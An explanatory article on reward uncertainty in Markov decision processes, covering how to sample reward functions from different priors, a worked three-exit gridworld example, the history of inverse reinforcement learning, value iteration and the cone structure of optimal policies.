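# Reward Uncertainty: Sampling Possible Reward Functions to See How Optimal Behaviour Varies

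## Background: decision problems in which the reward is unknown

Reward uncertainty means not knowing which objective a decision-maker should pursue, or which one it already pursues. Machine learning researchers usually represent it as a probability distribution over reward functions. A reward function is a rule that scores the situations an agent can get into, and an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a program, an animal or a person. One can sample many reward functions from the distribution, find the best behaviour for each, and see how much the behaviours differ. Sometimes they barely differ, so an observer can predict what the agent will do without knowing what it is maximising.

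### Markov decision processes

The usual setting for this work is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities do not depend on anything earlier.

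A reward can depend on the state alone or on both the state and the action. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), use rewards that depend only on the state, because there is typically little information about the value of individual actions when inferring rewards. The running example below does the same. With N states, a reward function is then a list of N numbers, or a point in N-dimensional space, so a probability distribution over reward functions is an ordinary distribution over points in that space.

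A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. To score one, start it somewhere and add up the rewards of the states it passes through, multiplying by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A policy's value V from a starting state is the discounted sum of its rewards, averaged over the possible paths if the transitions are random. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 10, so discounting also keeps an endless sum finite.

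A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected discounted sum of rewards from any starting state. Every reward function on a finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and some have many. For example, if every state has the same reward, all policies are optimal. The standard test for optimality uses the action value, written Q, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking an action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it picks an action with the highest action value under that policy.

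Another way to write the value is better suited to problems with many candidate reward functions. A policy's visit distribution lists the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted by γ per step. Multiplying each state's count by its reward and adding up the results gives V. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) builds its theory on this form. The visits depend only on the environment, the policy and γ, so someone who has computed them once can score the same policy under a thousand reward functions with one weighted sum for each.

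### The three-exit grid

Many examples in this field are gridworlds, MDPs whose states are cells of a grid and whose actions are moves between cells. They make good test beds because they are small enough to solve exactly. For instance, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use randomised gridworlds with known transitions to check a fast approximate method against a slower, more accurate one.

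The three-exit grid has five cells: a start S, a junction J, and exits A, B and C. From S the agent can go left to exit A, go right to J, or wait. At J it can go to exit B, go to exit C, or wait, but it cannot return to S. An agent that enters an exit stays there forever and receives that exit's reward (a, b or c, respectively) at every step. The reward at S and J is zero, and every move always succeeds.

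Take the policy that goes left. The agent is at S at step 0, collecting nothing, and in A from step 1 onwards, so its value is

γa + γ²a + γ³a + … = γa/(1−γ).

Going right and then to B costs one more step. The agent is at S at step 0, at J at step 1 and in B from step 2, which gives

γ²b + γ³b + γ⁴b + … = γ²b/(1−γ),

and C works the same way with c in place of b. All three values share the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. Dividing it out leaves a for exit A, γb for exit B and γc for exit C. Division by a positive constant cannot change which policy is best, and the normalised numbers are easier to read: each is on the scale of a reward per step, with a penalty of one factor of γ for the detour through J.

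The agent has three choices at S and three at J, so there are nine policies that fix one action per state. Starting from S, these policies produce only five different outcomes, because the choice at J matters only if the agent goes there.

| Path from S | Discounted visits (γ = 0.9) | Value | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to A | S 1, A 9 | 9a | a |
| Right, then B | S 1, J 0.9, B 8.1 | 8.1b | 0.9b |
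| Right, then C | S 1, J 0.9, C 8.1 | 8.1c | 0.9c |
| Wait at S for ever | S 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wait at J | S 1, J 9 | 0 | 0 |

The visits in each row add up to 10 because every policy spends every step in some state. The best normalised value from S is therefore the largest of a, γb, γc and 0. If exit A's reward is positive, exit B is better than A only when its reward is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as large. At γ = 0.5 it would have to be more than twice as large, and at γ = 0.99 about one per cent larger. Waiting is best only when no exit has a positive reward.

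Turner and colleagues normalise in the same way when they measure how much an agent can achieve from a given state. They subtract the reward of the starting state, which the agent cannot control, and then multiply by (1−γ)/γ, because otherwise the values tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. In the three-exit grid, the subtraction has no effect because the starting state has zero reward.

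### Whose uncertainty?

Now suppose that a, b and c are unknown. It matters a good deal who does not know them.

Sometimes the agent itself is unsure of its objective, as when a robot must act on its owner's behalf with only a rough idea of what the owner wants. In other cases an observer does not know the agent's objective, though the agent may. Turner and colleagues describe a developer who expects to deploy a system in a known environment without knowing the exact reward it will pursue. Ramachandran and Amir mention researchers who model animal and human learning, and poker programs that play better against fallible people after estimating what those people value, including a preference for certain hands.

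The two cases use largely the same mathematics: a distribution over reward functions, a value for each policy under each function, and Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. But the same numbers can lead to opposite answers. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely on the three-exit grid, one with (a, b, c) = (0.6, 1, 0) and the other with (0.6, 0, 1). An observer who knows that the agent knows its own reward can predict with certainty that it will go right, because the better of B and C is worth 0.9 after the detour and A is worth 0.6. If the agent itself doesn't know which function is true and has no prospect of learning more, it does better to go left. Exit A is worth 0.6 for sure, while B and C are each worth 0.9 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.45. A sign at J that revealed the true function would make right the better choice again, since going right would then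 be worth 0.9.

So even if going right is optimal for every reward function that might be the true one, it does not follow that an agent unsure of its reward should go right. The two claims are easy to confuse because both calculations use the same distribution and optimal policies.

The division between observers and agents unsure of their objective isn't perfectly clean. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish reward learning, which aims to estimate someone's reward function as accurately as possible, from apprenticeship learning, which aims to decide one's own behaviour after watching an expert. An apprentice fits both descriptions, because it first watches the expert and then acts while unsure of its objective. Reward learning and apprenticeship learning use the same distribution over reward functions but optimise different quantities.

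Uncertainty about one's own objective also fits somewhat awkwardly into standard decision theory. London and Mohseni (2025) point out that the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility apply to an agent with stable values that can be represented by a single utility function, unique up to a change of zero point and unit. Humans, machines and institutions typically don't meet this condition. Using a distribution over reward functions relaxes it only partly, because the agent no longer has to know the right function but there must still be one.

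### Where the idea came from

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, normally starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. The study of unknown rewards began with the reverse problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Control theorists had worked on a version of this problem, called inverse optimal control, since Kalman in 1964, and Stuart Russell posed it for machine learning in 1998. In his formulation, which Ramachandran and Amir restate, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. This problem became known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

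The main obstacle is that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, an observation Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit to Russell. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. On the three-exit grid, if an agent goes left and left is optimal, then a is at least 0.9b, at least 0.9c and at least 0. These conditions leave an unbounded region of possible rewards, including the function that gives zero reward everywhere and so makes every policy optimal.

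Ng and Russell then gave three algorithms for choosing from this set. Two need the agent's entire policy, and the third needs only a finite number of observed trajectories. To choose among the candidates, they proposed heuristics that favour a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms worse ones by as much as possible. The resulting problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. The algorithms still return only one reward function, even though others explain the observed behaviour equally well.

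Ramachandran and Amir infer a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They start from a prior, which represents belief before any evidence, treat each observed action as evidence, and end with a posterior, the distribution after the evidence. They motivate this with a four-state MDP in which a single policy has at least three reasonable explanations, each placing the high reward in a different state. Their approach also allows for an expert who makes mistakes, and does not need a complete policy as input. Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the whole posterior. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well however many demonstrations there are, and in practice the number of demonstrations is limited, which adds further uncertainty.

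That work mostly concerned the observer's uncertainty, with the apprentice as a borderline case. Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, built the uncertainty into the agent from the start. He worried that a very capable agent designed to maximise expected rewards would often act in conflict with people's goals, since maximising reward is not a human goal. He proposed value learners, which can learn and maximise a utility function they do not initially know, provided that their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. (A utility function plays the part of the reward function here, in a more general setting than the MDP.) *Value Learning*, a wiki page on the online forum LessWrong, quotes his proposal, in which the agent has "a pool of possible utility functions and a probability distribution" that depends on its history of interaction. The agent then picks actions by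 their expected value over the pool. If the designers misjudge what counts as evidence, the agent will learn the wrong utility function.

In 2019 Russell combined the two lines of work in three principles for beneficial AI. As Bajgar and colleagues summarise them, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Bajgar and colleagues regard apprenticeship learning from a posterior over rewards as one way to apply these principles.

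### The procedure in four steps

The basic procedure is the same whether the distribution describes an agent's doubts or an observer's.

1. Choose a probability distribution over reward functions. It may express near-total ignorance, or it may be a posterior that already takes observed behaviour into account.
2. Draw a number of reward functions from it.
3. Solve the MDP for each draw, which yields an optimal policy, or several in case of a tie.
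4. Compare the policies: which actions recur, which change, and with what features of the reward.

Here are five illustrative draws for the three-exit grid, chosen by hand to show the range of outcomes.

| Draw (a, b, c) | A: a | B: 0.9b | C: 0.9c | Best from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.30, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.54 | left to A |
| (0.50, 0.55, 0.20) | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.18 | left to A |
| (0.40, 0.70, 0.10) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.09 | right, then B |
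| (0.30, 0.20, 0.90) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.81 | right, then C |
| (−0.20, −0.50, −0.10) | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.09 | wait at S, or right and wait at J |

In the second row, exit B has a higher reward than exit A, but going to A is still better by 0.005 because B takes an extra step to reach. The third and fourth rows have different optimal destinations but the same optimal first move. In the last row, every exit has a negative reward, so the agent does best never to enter one. It can avoid them equally well from S or from J, so two policies are tied for optimal.

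The simplest way to compare the actions is to count the draws in which each is optimal. Left is an optimal first move in two of the five draws, right in three and waiting in one. The counts add up to six because right and waiting tie in one draw, which counts for both. With enough random draws, the share in which an action is optimal approaches what Turner and colleagues call its optimality probability, which is the probability, over the distribution of reward functions, that some optimal policy takes that action in that state. Their definition counts ties in the same way.

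Sampling makes the calculation feasible, since nobody can solve an MDP separately for infinitely many reward functions, but the answer still depends on the distribution chosen in step one. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with distributions that put all their weight on one reward function, which can make an action's optimality probability 1 or 0 depending on which function is chosen. On the three-exit grid, left would always be the best move under a distribution confined to functions like the first row, and never the best move under one confined to functions like the fourth.

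## Choosing a distribution over reward functions

In the first step, the modeller decides what a reward may depend on, which fixes the set of possible reward functions, and then how to spread probability over that set. The modeller chooses the set first because some sets are so large that every behaviour is optimal for some reward function in them.

### What a reward may depend on

A reward function can score states, R(s), state–action pairs, R(s, a), or whole transitions, R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the state the agent lands in. On the three-exit grid, scoring states takes five numbers, one per cell. Scoring state–action pairs takes nine: three for the actions at S, three for those at J, and one for staying in each exit. Scoring transitions also takes nine, because every move succeeds. When moves are random, one action can lead to several transitions, each with its own reward.

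Ng and Russell assigned rewards to states, Cao and colleagues assigned them to state–action pairs, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned them to transitions.

If rewards can depend on actions, every policy is optimal for some reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this by giving a reward of 0 for any action the policy might take in the current state and −1 for any other action. Following the policy then earns 0, the highest possible total. If the policy fixes one action per state, it is the only optimal policy for that reward. When such rewards are allowed, the claim that an agent maximises some reward function therefore rules out no behaviour.

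Rewards on states alone are more restrictive. Imagine a world with two states, in which the agent can stay or switch at every step, and an agent that always switches. If one state pays more than the other, the agent would do better to stay there, so perpetual switching is optimal only if both states pay the same, and a constant reward favours no policy over any other. With constant rewards set aside, no state-only reward makes perpetual switching optimal, whereas a state–action reward of 0 for switching and −1 for staying does so at once. Turner and colleagues use state-only rewards and can leave such behaviour out of their calculations, because it is never the unique best plan. (The three-exit grid doesn't show this contrast. If S and J could have rewards too, each of its nine policies would be the only optimal one for some state-only reward.)

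Some objectives can't be expressed even with state–action or transition rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that every reward function has a set of permitted actions for each state, and that a policy is optimal if and only if it chooses from these actions, in any mixture. So no reward function can express "always go in the same direction", because if going left everywhere and going right everywhere are both optimal, then so is alternating between them. Nor can a reward function make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability uniquely optimal. Any distribution over reward functions therefore gives these objectives no weight.

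Larger sets also contain more functions that behaviour cannot distinguish. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for both outcomes is worth the same on average as 2 for one and nothing for the other. Skalse and Abate point out that this ambiguity disappears when rewards depend only on the state and action. Another ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a path the additions cancel, except for −Φ at the start, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Among functions that reward exactly one transition, no two differ by shaping. But Skalse and Abate warn that a restriction like this helps only if the true reward function satisfies it.

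### Four families on the three-exit grid

The simplest prior draws each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution:

R(s) ~ Uniform(−1, 1), separately for every s.

Sampling a reward function from the independent uniform prior takes one call to a random number generator per state. The prior assumes that every value in a fixed range is equally likely and that one state's reward carries no information about another's. Turner and colleagues use the range from 0 to 1 for their main example, and Ramachandran and Amir use −Rmax to Rmax. The usual justification is that this prior has the maximum entropy of all distributions over lists of numbers in a fixed range, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Ramachandran and Amir also allow a flat prior over all real numbers for anyone who doesn't want to set a bound, but it can't be sampled because its total weight is infinite.

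One can still draw each state's reward independently but change the shape of the distribution. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution centred on zero when most states have rewards close to zero. For planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goals have high ones, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. But the formula they give is symmetric, so on average half the states would have rewards in the upper half of the range. Someone who expects few goals would need a version skewed towards low rewards.

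A single-goal prior goes much further in that direction:

R(s) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise.

Picking a goal g at random gives one sampled reward function. This assumes that the agent wants one thing and is indifferent between all the ways of missing it, so no outcome is worse than missing the goal. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) uses a variant for agents that train without any reward and must later act on one they have never seen. It sets the reward at the goal to 1/ρ(g), where ρ(g) is the goal's share of the states in the training data. In a continuous space, an agent with some randomness in its actions usually has no chance of hitting one exact point, so without this factor all values would shrink to zero. The factor doesn't change the best policy for any one goal, but it gives rarely seen goals more influence when values are averaged over many draws.

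Sparse priors cover the cases between a reward in one place and a reward everywhere. In an environment with M transitions, the modeller draws a whole number k uniformly from 1 to M, chooses k different transitions at random, draws a reward for each from Uniform(−1, 1), and sets the rest to zero. This suits a modeller who thinks most transitions may not matter but doesn't know how many do. With k uniform, just over half of the transitions have a reward on average (five of nine on the three-exit grid), so the draws aren't very sparse. Giving small k more probability makes them sparser.

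Ollivier places rewards on k randomly chosen states and draws a weight for each. When k = 1, each sampled reward function has a single goal with a random weight. If the weights are Gaussian and he divides the rewards by √k, the prior approaches independent Gaussian rewards at every state as k grows.

A feature-based prior describes each state by a short list of features φ(s) and gives each feature a weight:

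R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Only the weight vector w is random. We can sample it uniformly from the unit sphere by drawing an independent standard Gaussian number for each feature and dividing the resulting vector by its Euclidean norm. Every direction is equally likely, so each feature can count as good or bad. A Dirichlet distribution makes the weights non-negative with a sum of one, which suits features that everyone agrees are good but whose relative importance is uncertain. We can sample from the flat Dirichlet distribution by drawing an independent standard exponential number for each feature and dividing each number by the total. Both priors assume that the features capture everything that matters.

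Suppose the two features on the three-exit grid are warmth and light. Exit A is warm and dark, so φ(A) = (1, 0). Exit B is cold and bright, so φ(B) = (0, 1). Exit C is halfway between them on both features, so φ(C) = (0.5, 0.5). Both features are zero at S and J. Here is one illustrative draw from each family, with values normalised as before.

| Family | Draw | A | B | C | Best from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
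| Independent uniform | a = 0.31, b = −0.74, c = 0.52 | 0.31 | −0.67 | 0.47 | right, then C |
| Single goal | g = B | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | right, then B |
| Sparse transitions | k = 2: staying in A pays 0.3, moving from J to B pays 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0 | left to A |
| Weighted features | w = (0.6, 0.8), so a = 0.6, b = 0.8, c = 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 | right, then B |

In the sparse draw, staying in exit A is worth more than entering exit B, even though entering B has the larger reward. The agent receives 0.8 once for entering B, which is worth 0.72 after discounting. Staying in A gives 0.3 at every step from step 1 onwards, for a discounted total of 2.7. When rewards are assigned to transitions, whether a transition can repeat may matter more than the size of its reward.

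The features also ensure that no choice of weights makes going to exit C the only best plan. C's reward is always halfway between those of A and B, so it can't exceed both, and C is no closer than either. If a modeller sampled a million weight vectors and found that the agent never needed to visit C, that result would follow from the features alone and would not be evidence about the agent.

### Correlated rewards, lists, ensembles and simple functions

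Gaussian processes let the modeller state directly how strongly rewards are related. The modeller supplies a mean reward μ(s) for each state and a kernel k(s, s′), which gives the covariance between the rewards of two states. On a finite set of states the rewards then have the joint density

p(r) ∝ exp(−½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)),

where Σ is the table of covariances. To sample, find a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, draw a list z of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and compute r = μ + Lz. If exits B and C both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, this reduces to b = z₁ and c = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. The draw z = (0.5, −0.2) gives b = 0.5 and c = 0.28.

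With a Gaussian process prior over reward functions, choosing a kernel means making an assumption about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) calls the prior a subjective distribution, with the mean expressing the learner's belief and the covariance the learner's confidence in it. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) justifies the Gaussian form partly because it represents doubt around a best guess and partly because it keeps later calculations tractable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats Gaussian processes as a way to put a prior directly on reward functions when the modeller would rather not assume a parametric form.

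The environment can also determine which states a prior treats as similar. Ollivier's prior penalises the squared difference in reward between consecutive states in the training data, so states one step apart tend to have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir use an Ising prior, from the physics of magnets, for adventure games in which the agent gathers treasure. Each state in these games records facts such as whether a door is locked, and neighbouring states differ in one fact. Once the agent has the treasure, the lock no longer matters, so states that differ only in whether the door is locked should have about the same value.

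A finite list of hypotheses is easier to handle. The modeller writes down candidates r₁, …, r_n with probabilities p₁, …, p_n and samples one according to those probabilities. The earlier example of an agent unsure of its objective used a list of two. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) compute policies from such lists in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. A list can also approximate a continuous distribution, since most methods for computing a posterior return a finite set of samples. But using a list as the prior assumes that it includes the true reward function, because a function left off has probability zero and Bayes' rule cannot raise that probability, whatever the evidence.

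When the reward model is a neural network, a distribution over its parameters is a distribution over reward functions, but it is usually too large to compute exactly. A common substitute is an ensemble, in which several networks are trained on the same human judgements from different random starting points and each is treated as one draw from the distribution. This assumes that the networks disagree where the data don't determine the reward. But because they share data and design, they can also make the same mistakes, and their agreement can then wrongly suggest that the reward is known.

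Priors that favour simple reward functions give each function a weight that falls with the length of its shortest description, for instance 2^(−L) for a description of L bits. One can list short formulas and sample them with those weights, or approximate description length with a simpler measure, such as the number of non-zero rewards. Description length depends on the language used, so "reward 1 for warmth" is short if warmth is a basic term but long if the language has only cell coordinates.

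### Why no distribution is neutral

A uniform prior is still an assumption, because it is uniform only in the quantity the modeller chose to draw. Suppose exit A's reward is the floor area of a square room whose side is at most 1. If one modeller draws the side uniformly between 0 and 1, the side is below 0.5 half the time, so the area is below 0.25 half the time. If another modeller draws the area uniformly, it is below 0.25 only a quarter of the time. Maximum entropy doesn't settle which prior to use, because the entropy of a continuous quantity also changes when side is converted to area. Feature weights raise the same problem. If the weights for warmth and light are independent and uniform, then so are a and b, but their average, c, is more likely to fall near the middle of its range.

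The distribution also needs a convention for scale. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the same preferences can be represented at any scale. This doesn't affect counts of how often an action is optimal, but it does affect average values, because a draw with rewards in the hundreds will dominate one with rewards near 1. Common remedies are to bound the rewards, fix the norm of the reward vector, or fix the total. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) draws the rewards of all states from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them sum to one. In a model of an imperfect agent, larger rewards have the same effect on behaviour as more precise choices, and one advantage of fixing the total is that it separates the two. The drawback of the Dirichlet distribution is that no state can have a negative reward.

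The zero point can matter too. The three-exit grid fixes the rewards of S and J at zero, so waiting is essentially never optimal when exit rewards range from 0 to 1, but it is optimal in one draw out of eight when they range from −1 to 1. If all five cells drew their rewards from the same distribution, the choice between these ranges would make no difference, because shifting and rescaling every reward together changes no optimal policy.

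Normalising the numbers does not normalise what is at stake either. Suppose every cell of the grid has a reward of 1, except exit A, which has a reward of 1.01 in one function and 0.99 in another. The two functions are nearly the same as lists of numbers, but A is the best place to be under the first and the worst under the second. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, even when all reward functions must have the same length as vectors, some pairs can be arbitrarily close together and still rank policies in opposite orders.

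Independence is probably the strongest of these assumptions, because it ignores how similar states are. Suppose exit C in the three-exit grid is split into two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper. Under independent draws, the agent now has three chances of a high reward beyond the junction instead of two, so going right looks better, even though nobody would think the split relevant. Under a Gaussian process with a correlation near 1 between the two rooms, the split would make almost no difference. Independence also limits learning, since an agent told that exit B is excellent would learn nothing about C, however alike they are.

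### Uniform priors and informed priors

The uniform prior still has advantages. It is quick to sample and easy to reproduce, and it treats every state alike, so a modeller can't hide a preference for exit B in it. That makes it a useful baseline for asking how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the layout of its environment. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the prior as a way to encode knowledge of the problem but assumes a uniform one. Turner and colleagues try to avoid relying on any one prior by proving results about permutations of reward functions.

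Real objectives, however, rarely look like independent noise. People who design rewards tie them to things they can observe, such as points scored or ore collected, and few could specify a separate number for each of a trillion states. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) train agents on many made-up tasks before giving them a real one, which requires a prior over reward functions. They argue that completely random functions are no use for this because they have no pattern for a network to compress. Their prior is instead an equal mix of single goals, random linear functions and small neural networks with random weights. In simulated robot tasks, their agents matched or beat the leading methods, while earlier methods tended to do well on either goals or structured rewards but not both. That comparison tests the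 whole method, so it is only weak evidence for this particular mixture.

Ollivier is more sympathetic to uninformative priors. He objects that a prior made of random networks depends on how one sets the weights, and that the effects of this choice on performance are unclear. He argues that a mixture of several uninformative priors has the best chance of covering unknown tasks. He also notes that an agent can learn useful representations from such priors, because the dynamics of the environment supply structure that the rewards lack. He and Frans and colleagues still agree in part, since both favour mixtures that include single goals. Ollivier finds that dense Gaussian priors on their own can lead an agent to learn unexpectedly narrow features.

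A prior can also come from experience. Javed and colleagues mention distributions that an agent learns from earlier tasks. For an observer trying to predict a trained system, the relevant distribution would be over the objectives its training process tends to produce. Nobody can derive that distribution from first principles, but one could approximate it by training many systems with different random seeds and estimating each one's reward function. This is expensive and assumes that a reward function describes the trained systems reasonably well.

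Which prior is reasonable therefore depends on what the distribution is meant to represent. A forecast about trained systems needs a prior that matches how often different reward functions occur among those systems, and there is no particular reason to expect a uniform prior to do so. A robot unsure of its owner's wishes needs a prior that gives some probability to anything the owner might plausibly want, even if that means learning more slowly, because the robot can't learn a wish that its prior has ruled out.

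## Computing and comparing the optimal policies

Each sampled reward function turns the MDP into an ordinary planning problem with a known objective. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, describe how to solve it with linear programming, policy iteration or value iteration. Value iteration is the simplest to program. Linear programming is usually slow in practice, but it shows most clearly why the best policy stays the same for many sampled reward functions and then suddenly changes.

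### Value iteration for one draw

Richard Bellman devised value iteration in 1957. It starts from a guess at the value of every state and improves the guesses by looking one step ahead. When rewards depend on states, the update is

Vₖ₊₁(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The algorithm has four steps.

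1. Set V₀(s) to zero for every state.
2. For each state and action, average the current values of the next states, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Take the largest of these averages in each state, multiply it by γ and add the state's own reward. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change.
4. In each state, pick the action whose next states have the highest average value.

A sweep is one pass through all the states. After k sweeps, Vₖ(s) is the largest discounted total an agent could collect if the process stopped after k rewards. Here is the calculation for the three-exit grid with (a, b, c) = (0.5, 0.9, 0.2).

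| Sweep | A | B | C | J | S | Best move from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.71 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.45 | left |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.44 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.86 | right |
| 4 | 1.72 | 3.10 | 0.69 | 2.20 | 1.39 | right |
| Limit | 5 | 9 | 2 | 8.1 | 7.29 | right |

Left looks better at first because the agent reaches exit A one step sooner, which matters a lot when few steps remain. By the third sweep, the horizon is long enough for exit B to make up for the detour. Dividing the final value at S, 7.29, by 9 gives the normalised value of 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9 as before.

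Each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. If two sets of guesses differ by at most e in any state, their averages over next states also differ by at most e, and so do the largest of those averages. Discounting then shrinks the difference to at most γe. In the grid, the largest error starts at 9, so getting every value within 0.01 of the truth takes 65 sweeps. With γ = 0.99 it takes 906, because the values are ten times as large and the errors shrink much more slowly.

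An accurate value doesn't guarantee the right action. With a = 0.8999, b = 1 and c = 0, exit A has a normalised value of 0.8999 and exit B 0.9, but value iteration prefers left for 65 sweeps and switches to right only on the 66th. If a is 0.899999, the switch comes on sweep 110, and the delay grows without limit as the gap closes. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) constructs a family of problems in which the number of sweeps needed for an exactly optimal policy can grow arbitrarily fast with the size of the problem. Nearly optimal policies are much easier to find. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) shows that for a fixed discount factor, reward size and tolerance, the work is polynomial in the number of state–action pairs.

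Policy iteration is an alternative when γ is close to 1. It computes the exact value of the current policy by solving a system of N linear equations, one per state, then switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until no switch helps. Solving the equations takes on the order of N³ operations, which is slow in large environments. But Littman and colleagues cite a result showing that policy iteration never needs more rounds than value iteration.

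### Repeating it for a thousand draws

The program then loops over the sampled reward functions. For each one, it runs value iteration and stores the optimal actions in every state, the visit distribution of an optimal policy and the reward function itself. The transition probabilities never change, so a modeller who has to estimate them does so only once. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) list this kind of reuse as an advantage of learning a model of the environment first, since new tasks then require no further interaction with the environment.

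The total number of operations is the number of draws times the number of sweeps per draw times the operations in each sweep. According to Feinberg and Huang, a sweep takes at most a constant times mn² operations for n states and m actions. In a gridworld each move leads to only a few cells, so a sweep takes closer to mn. With 10,000 cells, four deterministic moves, 100 sweeps and 1,000 draws, this comes to about four billion updates, which an ordinary computer can manage. If every action could lead to every state, the computation would take 10,000 times as much work.

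Sampling error is usually a bigger problem than solver error. The standard error of a share p estimated from n independent draws is √(p(1−p)/n). For a share of 0.40 and 1,000 draws, this is about 0.015, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.37 and 0.43. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take 240,000 draws. An action that is never optimal in 1,000 draws could still have a true share of up to about 0.003, at 95 per cent confidence.

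Modellers can save a lot of this effort by using the same draws for every setting they compare. Suppose they want to estimate how much less often exit A is best on the grid when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, with exit rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The true shares are 0.40 and 0.34, a difference of 0.06. If they take a separate sample of 1,000 draws for each discount factor, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.022. Using one sample of 1,000 draws for both reduces the standard error to about 0.0075, because only the draws in which the best exit changes contribute to the difference.

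### Why each policy owns a cone

Solving the MDP afresh for every draw hides a simple structure. Fix a policy π, write P_π for the table of its transition probabilities from state to state, and write r for the list of state rewards. The policy's values satisfy V = r + γP_πV. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, prove that equations of this kind have exactly one solution, which for state rewards is

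V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r.

The inverse matrix does not depend on the reward, and its row for the starting state is the policy's visit distribution f. So the policy's value from that state is f·r, which is linear in the reward. If the reward function is an average of two others, each policy's value is the average of its values under those two.

Policy i does at least as well as policy j when (fᵢ − fⱼ)·r ≥ 0. This inequality divides the space of reward vectors in half along a flat boundary through the origin. Policy i is optimal from the starting state for the reward vectors that satisfy the inequality for every other policy j. These vectors form a cone, so any positive multiple of one of them is also in the cone.

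On the three-exit grid with zero reward at S and J, the earlier conditions for going left (a ≥ 0.9b, a ≥ 0.9c and a ≥ 0) define exit A's cone. Exit B's cone is defined by 0.9b ≥ a, b ≥ c and b ≥ 0, and exit C's by the same conditions with b and c swapped. Waiting is optimal where no exit has a positive reward. The optimality probability of a policy is the probability that the prior assigns to its cone. Sampling can estimate this probability when the cone is too complicated to integrate over.

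Linear programming shows the same result in terms of policies. In the version that Littman and colleagues describe, visits are treated as a flow in which the amount leaving each state equals the amount that starts there plus the discounted amount that arrives. The flows that obey this rule form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to the policies that fix one action per state. A reward vector gives a direction, and the best policy is at the corner furthest in that direction. A small change in direction usually leaves the same policy best, but a large enough change makes another policy best.

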